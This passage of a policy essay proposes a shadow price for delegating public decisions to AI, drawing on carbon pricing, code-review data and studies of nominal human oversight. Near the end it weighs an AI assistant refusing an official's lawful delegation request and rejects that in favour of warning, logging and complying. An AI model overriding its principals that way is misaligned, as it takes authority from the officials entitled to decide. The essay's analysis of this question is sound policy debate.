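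On 24 April 2006 an allowance to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide cost €30. Several countries then published their 2005 emissions, which were much lower than traders had expected, and by 2 May the price was €11.50, as IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reported. The price recovered a little, then fell below €1 by the start of 2007 and later settled under 20 cents, according to the French research institute Ifri. It collapsed because the cap no longer forced anyone to cut emissions, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide did about as much harm in 2007 as in 2006.

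Firms could move allowances between years within the trial phase, but they generally could not save them for the next phase, which began in 2008 with a lower cap. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, call this a major design flaw, though an understandable one, because governments wanted to stop any failure in the trial from making it harder to meet their Kyoto Protocol commitments, which also began in 2008. If firms had been able to save spare allowances, they would have had a reason to pay for them in 2007. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* presents statistical evidence that French and Polish bans on saving allowances contributed to the low prices.

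The European carbon price later recovered, and allowances sold at auction for an average of €73.43 in 2025, according to ICAP's profile of the scheme, *Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Human authority might not recover so easily, because an agency that dismisses its caseworkers while the delegation price is zero may be unable to rehire them when the price rises.

Officials could get an earlier warning by publishing the surplus above the floor alongside the price. If the surplus is 120,000 decisions and falls by 40,000 each quarter, the agency will reach the floor in nine months. Officials could also put a value on steps taken now that will make the floor harder to meet later. Suppose the agency has a surplus this year but expects to fall 150,000 decisions short next year. If it closed a training course now, staff would decide 20,000 fewer renewals next year and would have to decide 20,000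 more new applications instead, at an extra £9 each, or £180,000 in total. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the closure therefore costs about £174,000 in today's money, even though this year's delegation price is zero.

### Separate prices for years and domains

Britain could let its carbon price rise smoothly because its emissions rules allowed it to move cuts between years. A floor that people must meet every year does not allow this, so each year has its own price. The figures below assume that the licensing agency has the same four options each year and that the baseline falls over time.

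| Year | Baseline | Gap | Delegation price (£) | Least total cost (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 6 | 240,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 15 | 1,020,000 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 40 | 4,270,000 |

The three years cost £5.53 million in total. If the agency could save surplus human decisions for later, it would keep 160,000 extra decisions each year, at a price of £15 every year and a total cost of £3.51 million. But in the third year people would decide only 310,000 cases, 90,000 below the floor. The yearly rule costs about £2 million more, and in return the agency always has enough people at work to take over from the AI system.

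Borrowing from later years would be riskier than saving. The agency would keep fewer decisions now and promise to keep more later, when the people it needed might have left or lost practice. The European carbon scheme allowed borrowing within its trial phase, but a year's delay in cutting emissions did no lasting harm. Ellerman and Joskow explain that firms received each year's allowances two months before they had to account for the previous year's emissions, so they could use the new allowances to cover a shortfall.

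Domains also need separate floors and prices when human control in one can't make up for its loss in another. Suppose that the first two options in the agency's list belong to one domain, licensing, and the other two to a second, appeals and new applications. Legislators want human authority in both, so they split the gap of 150,000 into 50,000 for the first domain and 100,000 for the second. The first domain then has a price of £2. The second has a price of £40, because its 70,000 new applications aren't enough to close its gap. The total cost rises from £1.02 million to £2.35 million. Legislators should pay the extra £1.33 million only if a human decision on a renewal can't make up for the loss of one on an appeal.

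Pooling domains can also hide a local shortfall. During the European trial phase, four countries, including Britain, emitted more than their allocations, while the total stayed below the cap. That was acceptable because carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere. If one floor covered ten agencies, the delegation price could be zero even if one of them had no human decision-makers left.

### Evidence on human review

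Data on retention costs have to come from organisations that are now delegating decisions. Software companies have some of the best records, because programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. People can keep the decision to approve a pull request or delegate it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling adopted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

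The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while about half were still approved without comment. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the study, the company also began to let an AI system review and automatically approve some changes.

These figures show that a company can meet a floor set as a number while missing one set as a share. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had 310 in April 2026. The number with a human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, although their share almost halved. The company would still have comfortably met a floor on the number. To restore the share to 39 per cent, reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 pull requests, 56 more than they did.

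Silent approvals might be equivalent to the licensing agency's £2 option. They are quick, and some reviewers may approve changes without reading them. But others may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, so analysts can't remove all silent approvals from the list. Analysts would need to know how long reviewers spent on each change and whether the reviewers noticed mistakes inserted on purpose.

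He and colleagues do not give the cost of a review. If a proper review took half an hour and an engineer's time cost £60 an hour, both invented figures, it would cost £30 before subtracting the cost of automated review. He and colleagues did measure the time from the first human review to adoption, but this cannot replace the half hour because it includes waiting, which delays the project without taking up the reviewer's working day. After the company set its goal, this period was about 20 per cent longer for pull requests written by AI than for others of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI-written requests also received about 9 per cent more human comments, which suggests that they took somewhat more effort to review.

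The evidence on quality is mixed. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If these measures captured quality fully, the extra human reviews would have prevented few errors, and no savings from better decisions would offset their cost. But He and colleagues warn that the measures miss many defects, as well as incidents and how hard the code is to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

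The study also found that monthly spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19. The pull requests were also larger, so the same work may not have become more expensive. Still, analysts should use an organisation's actual AI bill rather than assume that AI will get cheaper, because a high bill lowers the extra cost of keeping people.

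Results from one company that had adopted AI enthusiastically, with unlimited tool budgets, may not apply elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

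The rate was below 30 per cent for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many AI agents at once. Reviewers checked only about half of this group's work even before AI coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference. A few very productive contributors may account for much of the unreviewed work. He and colleagues found that, among requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. The shortage of review seems to come more from the volume of work than from whether AI wrote a particular change. If so, retention costs will rise as an organisation tries to keep more decisions, because each extra one takes time from reviewers who are already busy.

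Some of that cost may not appear in any budget. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and received 239 valid responses. Of the respondents, 77.8 per cent said they had seen more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the person who saves time by using AI may pass work to somebody else. An appraisal should count the reviewer's time even if the reviewer's employer doesn't pay for any extra hours.

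### The cost of keeping skills in use

A search up to October 2026 found no estimate of what it costs to keep people practised at making decisions. The cost probably includes training, supervision and the slower work of people who are still learning. Much of it is fixed, which causes a problem for the delegation price.

In the licensing agency's disputed cases, for example, the retention cost of £40 might consist of £30 for staff time and £10 for a £1 million training centre, shared among 100,000 decisions. If the agency needs only 30,000 of those decisions, it still has to pay for the whole centre, and the cost of each decision rises to about £63. Once the centre is open, though, one more decision costs only £30. Analysts should use £30 to appraise a small change, and count the full £1 million when they decide whether to open or close the centre.

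A government could measure most of these costs directly. It could randomly assign similar cases to caseworkers with full authority or to an AI system, then record the staff time, delays, errors and successful appeals for each. To estimate the cost of practice, it could vary how many cases each caseworker decides and later test the caseworkers on difficult ones. The trial would not need to put a value on human authority, but it would have to cover the most expensive option the agency is likely to need, because that option determines the price.

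### How often to revise the price

The Department of Energy and Climate Change thought it would be enough to review the carbon price every five years. It did not expect new policies to raise emissions so much between reviews that the price would be wrong, though it allowed for an early review if targets changed sharply. It decided against using market prices for allowances, partly because they were volatile and would have required very frequent updates.

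Five years would be far too long for delegation. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90 per cent, mostly in the ten months after the company set its goal. Anthropic's index of AI-led research also rose steeply in six months. Government agencies may move more slowly, but even a modest decline could make a price obsolete within a year.

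With a floor of 400,000, the licensing agency's price is £15 while its baseline is between 220,000 and 290,000. If the baseline starts at 250,000 and falls by 10,000 a month, it will reach the bottom of that range in three months. After 13 months it will be 120,000, and any further fall will leave the agency unable to meet the floor even with all four options. A five-yearly review would come almost four years after that point.

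An outdated price leads to bad choices. Suppose the correct price has risen to £40 but officials still use £15, and they approve a project that delegates 5,000 decisions and saves £20 on each. The project saves £100,000, but to stay at the floor the agency must keep 5,000 other decisions under human control at £40 each, which costs £200,000.

A sensible compromise would be to update the baseline every quarter but revise the price only when the gap moves into a different part of the cost list. The government could publish the whole list in advance, with prices of £6 for a gap of 100,000, £15 for 150,000 and £40 for 250,000. Officials could then look up the new price without waiting for a full review. The method would stay the same across projects, even though the price changed. Retention costs would still need their own review, perhaps every year, because AI systems change quickly.

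The baseline will be hard to update once the floor takes effect. The law will then require people to decide about 400,000 cases a year, so a count of human decisions will no longer show how many they would have decided without the floor. The European scheme had the same difficulty, because emissions in 2005 were lower than forecast partly because governments had overestimated them and possibly also because firms had already made cuts in response to the carbon price. The licensing agency could estimate its baseline from similar agencies without a floor, or from the number of decisions that its managers apply to delegate. Managers who wanted a lower floor might inflate that number to make the floor look more expensive, so an outside body would need to check the applications.

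## Applying the price to a single decision and checking that it works

A manager at the invented licensing agency wants a new AI system to decide 2,000 licence transfers a year that people now decide. The agency is exactly at its floor of 400,000 human decisions, and the delegation price is £15. The manager must answer five questions.

1. Does a floor cover these decisions? If a law reserves them for people, the proposal ends here. If no floor applies, or people already decide many more cases than it requires, the price is zero.
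2. How much does each decision count towards the floor?
3. How much does delegating each decision save, after allowing for any change in mistakes and delays?
4. Is that saving larger than the price multiplied by the decision's weight?
5. Which other decisions will people keep instead, and where will the agency record them?

Each transfer has a weight of one. A person decides it for £32 and the AI system for £4, a difference of £28. The system gets one more transfer wrong in every hundred, and a mistake costs £300 on average, so the net saving is £25. This is more than £15, so the agency should delegate the transfers. But that would put the agency 2,000 decisions below its floor, so staff must keep 2,000 new applications that the AI system would otherwise have taken. The agency saves £50,000 on the transfers, spends £30,000 on the applications and ends up £20,000 better off.

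If the net saving were only £10, the agency would spend £30,000 to save £20,000, so people should keep the transfers. In both cases, the agency cannot pay £15 a decision and leave the gap open, because the floor can be met only with decisions, not money.

| Proposal | Weight of each decision | Price to beat (£) | Saving (£) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers with a small saving | 1 | 15 | 10 | People keep them |
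| Transfers with a large saving | 1 | 15 | 25 | The AI system takes them, and people keep as many others |
| Withdrawals of licences | 2 | 30 | 25 | People keep them |
| Checks in which staff have no power to disagree | 0 | 0 | 2 | The AI system takes them |

The £15 price holds only for small proposals, because once the agency has kept another 30,000 new applications, its next option is disputed cases at £40 each. Delegating 50,000 transfers at a saving of £25 each would therefore save £1.25 million but cost the same amount (30,000 at £15 plus 20,000 at £40). Delegating only 30,000 would leave a gain of £300,000. Fifteen managers who each delegated 2,000 transfers would also use up the 30,000, so somebody has to keep a running total.

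The record should include the weight and the evidence for it, the expected saving, the price and its date, and the decisions people will keep in exchange. It should also include a date for comparing the forecast with what happened.

### How officials used carbon values

Britain's experience with carbon suggests that officials would follow such a procedure unevenly. In 2005, three years after the government recommended £70 per tonne of carbon, Watkiss and colleagues found that the energy regulator, Ofgem, was using values from zero to £35, when £35 was the bottom of the official range. The department in charge of building regulations tested zero, £70 and £140. Some analysts chose a low value because they doubted that the official one was robust. Other appraisals of policies that changed emissions left carbon out altogether, including some by organisations that used the value elsewhere.

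When analysts did use the carbon value, it made a large difference to some options for controlling fluorinated gases, but in road appraisals it was very small beside the other costs and benefits. A delegation price could likewise matter little in a project whose main purpose is something else, such as a new tax system.

By 2008 departments had to estimate and report the carbon effects of their policies. The Department of Energy and Climate Change then audited about 150 final impact assessments and found that 16, or 11 per cent, had put a figure on emissions. It considered compliance fairly good, because most policies had no effect on emissions and it found no clear case of an assessment wrongly omitting a figure. However, its own list includes an assessment, on energy certificates for buildings and a new advice service, that stated emissions would change but gave no amount.

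The list covers 18 final assessments. The auditors judged that 12 had applied the carbon value correctly, could not tell for 3, and gave no verdict on the other 3. The summary sheet for one of the 12, on small renewable energy installations at homes, gave a tenth of the true carbon benefit. A draft assessment of offshore electricity transmission used the price for the wrong year, held it constant when it should have risen, and left out 2013. Correcting the price alone would have raised the benefit from £720 million to about £830 million.

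In the final assessments, more than 99 per cent of the tonnes saved cost less than the carbon value. Ministers may have dropped expensive policies earlier for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the value changed any decision. When the auditors included draft assessments, the share fell to 47.5 per cent, mainly because of the subsidy for low-carbon heating. An audit of delegation prices should therefore cover both rejected and approved proposals, and recalculate a sample of each.

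It should also look for delegations that nobody appraised, perhaps by checking software contracts against staff numbers. Departments had to report on cost-effectiveness only for carbon savings above a certain size. A similar threshold for delegations would miss much of the delegation in an agency that handed over its caseload through hundreds of small changes.

### Who would use the price

A government appraiser could use the £15 much as officials use carbon values today, but it would guide only the government's own choices. The Department of Energy and Climate Change noted that a carbon value has no effect on firms or households until the government turns it into an incentive, such as a tax. The incentive may have to exceed the shadow price to overcome other barriers.

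A firm could encourage its managers to keep decisions with people by charging each department £15 for every decision it delegates to an AI system and giving the money to departments that keep theirs with people. The charge only moves money within the firm, so the real cost is the savings the firm gives up. If it keeps 10,000 decisions a year that an AI system could have taken for £12 less each, it spends £120,000 a year more than a rival that delegates them all. Some firms would accept this cost as insurance against the AI system failing. But a firm has no commercial reason to pay for society's share of the benefit, so voluntary charges would probably be too low.

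A regulator could sell permits instead. In an industry that makes a million decisions a year, with a floor of 400,000 made by people, it would sell 600,000 permits and require one for each delegated decision. If the industry's costs matched those of the licensing agency, permits would trade at about £15. The regulator would not need to know any firm's costs to run the scheme. However, one large firm could buy enough permits to delegate all its decisions, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum number of human decisions for each firm. Inspectors would have to check that people really made the decisions for which firms held no permit.

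Finally, the AI system itself could use the price. An official might ask an AI assistant to start deciding 500 transfers, which would save £10 each when the price is £15. If the assistant declines, it protects the floor even though no appraiser has seen the request. But it also overrules an official who may have the legal power to delegate, which conflicts with the aim of preserving human authority. The assistant may not know that one of the official's colleagues has agreed to keep 500 other decisions, and it can't see how many requests other copies of the system have accepted that day. Its developer could also change what it refuses for every customer at once.

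The assistant could instead tell the official that the batch saves less than the price and that people must keep 500 other decisions, then do the work and log the exchange. This leaves the official in charge, but an official who sees the same warning forty times a day will probably stop reading it, particularly if the department's budget depends on the savings.

A sensible default is for the system to state the cost, log it and comply, declining only when an authorised body has already forbidden the delegation. For example, the agency's rules might block any request at the floor that doesn't name the decisions people will keep in exchange. The system would then enforce a human rule, as accounting software does when it blocks a payment above an employee's limit. A named official should be able to lift the block in an emergency, on the record.

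The system also has to get the price from someone with the right to set it. For a public agency, an independent body should calculate the price from the legislature's floor and publish it. A company's board could set a higher price for the company's own work. The AI system's developer is a poor choice because it earns more when customers delegate more, and because its default price would also apply in countries whose legislatures chose different floors. The AI system should not set the price either, since a lower price would let it make more decisions.

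### When a direct limit works better

A price would add nothing at the benefits office, because everyone there already knows that staff must decide 10,000 claims a year, and chance determines which ones. A price is useful when savings differ among many managers and any mix of their decisions would meet the floor.

Lawmakers should also prefer a direct limit where a small shortfall could do severe damage, the case in which Weitzman's analysis favours fixing a quantity. The same applies where one decision can't replace another, as with the verdict in a murder trial.

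In most domains, a limit can determine how many decisions people keep while a price helps managers choose which ones. Using both also reduces the harm from some errors. If the price is £15 and a manager reports a £10 saving as £20, the agency will approve a delegation it should have rejected and lose £5. But under the limit, people keep another decision in exchange, so the number of human decisions stays the same. Under a £15 tax with no limit, the same false report would reduce that number.

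### Signatures without authority

The easiest way to evade a floor is to keep a person's name on decisions that an AI system has in effect made. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 oversight policies and criticised their common assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also warned that an agency can escape rules on fully automated decisions by adding a nominal human. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and several state bills.

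*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In a study of Kentucky courts, however, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier habits, so deference is not inevitable. A test of human authority in the first few months may therefore mislead in either direction.

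A larger experiment points to effort as one cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The size of the effect may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes, such as refusing a licence. But many offices create the same imbalance, because a caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

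Very short reviews and almost total agreement with the system are warning signs, though reviewers would also agree with a very good system. Inspectors can learn more by inserting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers correct 15 out of 100, while staff who see no recommendation decide 80 of the same 100 cases correctly, the reviews should not count towards the floor.

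The remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* include making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, limiting workloads and auditing a sample of agreements. Green goes further and favours oversight by institutions, under which an agency would have to show that its staff can oversee a system before using it.

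If better reviews raised the cost of the licensing agency's cheapest option from £2 to £8, the total cost of meeting the floor would rise by £360,000, to £1.38 million. That is still less than the £2.55 million the agency would pay without any genuine reviews, so the better reviews are worth buying.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this debate pays too much attention to the official, and that it also matters whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. Inspectors could check this by tracking how often applicants challenge decisions and win. A low number might mean that the decisions are good or that applicants don't know how to object, so inspectors would also have to ask some applicants whether they knew how.

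### Delegation outside the floor

An agency could also meet its floor by moving decisions outside the official count. Suppose the licensing agency gives 100,000 applications to a contractor whose AI system decides them all. If the floor is a share of 40 per cent, the agency now has to keep only 360,000 of its remaining 900,000 decisions with people, not 400,000. It could get a similar result by using a system that discards a fifth of applications before the count begins and calling this "sorting", even though the system has decided those cases.

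A higher price makes it more tempting to move decisions outside the floor, where they escape the price. If the agency's recorded caseload falls while the number of people receiving or losing licences stays the same, decisions may have been moved. The remedy is to count each decision by whom it affects, not by which organisation makes it or where the computer is. The European Union's privacy law already covers many foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

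This would not stop a whole business from leaving. An insurer might close its claims department in a country with a floor and serve foreign customers from a country without one. The first country would record no breach, just as Britain's carbon targets exclude the emissions from making imported goods. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on similar floors, but that would require the kind of bargaining that has made emissions targets hard to settle.

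### A price that reads as permission

People may treat a price as permission. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six centres then fined parents 10 shekels per child for being more than ten minutes late, and kept the fine for twelve weeks. The other four charged nothing. The number of late parents more than doubled after the fine was introduced, according to econlife's *unintended consequences from fines* (2018). It did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

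Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a penalty can change what people know about an arrangement whose terms are not fully spelled out. Parents may have worried about how a tired teacher would react, then learned that the consequence was a small charge. A manager who hesitates to automate benefit refusals might similarly go ahead once official guidance puts the price at £15.

This study tested one small fine at a few day-care centres, so it does not show that charges usually backfire. *Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) returned to the question with online survey experiments, which allow more control over conditions than a working day-care centre does. But what people say about lateness in a survey may differ from what they do.

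The risk is probably greatest for permits and internal charges, because someone who has paid may feel entitled to delegate. An enforced minimum number of human decisions would limit the damage. A day-care centre had no cap on late parents, whereas the licensing agency must keep another decision in human hands for each one it delegates. Extra proposals would therefore raise the price without reducing the number of human decisions.

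Officials should watch for a surge of proposals to delegate decisions soon after the price is introduced, especially kinds of decision that nobody had thought of delegating before. They could introduce the price in a few offices first and compare them with offices that don't use it. A trial matters because withdrawing the price might not restore the old reluctance to delegate, just as parents kept arriving late after day-care centres ended their fine for late pickup. Officials could also require a reason for each delegation besides its saving, and publish a list of decisions that no saving can justify delegating.

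### Lowering the floor

A legislature can lower a floor that it has set, and the savings are easy to see. Reducing the licensing agency's floor from 400,000 decisions to 350,000 would save £660,000 a year. It would also reduce the ability to take decisions back, but nobody would notice that loss until they needed to reverse a decision.

Britain's Climate Change Act, the law behind its carbon budgets and net zero target, is now under this kind of pressure. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party wins a majority at the next election, according to Ward's critique of the plan, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026), an article on the left-wing site Left Foot Forward, says she supported the net zero target when a Conservative government adopted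 it. It quotes her as saying that former MPs who still believe in such targets "are not coming back" as candidates.

The present government has still tightened the limits. In June 2026 it proposed a seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, which would bring emissions about 87 per cent below their 1990 level. It did so amid growing political division, with both the Conservatives and Reform UK promising to drop net zero policies (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*, reported the proposal and the division). Later that month, Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs gave the budget a comfortable majority (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*).

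Parliament's calendar then listed, for 2 September, a motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie to repeal the Act (UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026)). The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings, who opposes repeal, wrote that news of the motion's withdrawal broke the night before. The reason may have been procedural, because such motions are for backbenchers and Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary. Heylings wrote in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the motion would also have abolished the Climate Change Committee. On 5 October the shadow chancellor, Andrew Griffith, attacked net zero targets as harmful and set out plans to scrap a range of environmental rules (Holder (2026), *Shadow Chancellor vows to axe red tape and taxes*).

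The target is still law, but a new majority could repeal the Act and might remove the independent adviser too. A floor on human authority could be repealed in the same way. It would help if voters could see what they gained from the floor. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* lists protection from fossil fuel price shocks as the first reason for the new carbon budget. Supporters of a floor might similarly point to the chance to have a person reconsider a refused claim.

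Lowering the floor would sometimes be justified. For example, a lower floor might be enough if trials showed that an agency could rebuild its staff in three months instead of two years. The warning signs of an unjustified reduction are repeated waivers, late publication of the counts, a looser definition of a human decision, and arguments for lowering the floor that mention only the price.

Lawmakers could fix floors several years ahead, as they do with carbon budgets, and require ministers to publish the evidence for any reduction. They could also make the agency keep its staff and training for a set period after the vote, so that a later Parliament could still restore the floor.
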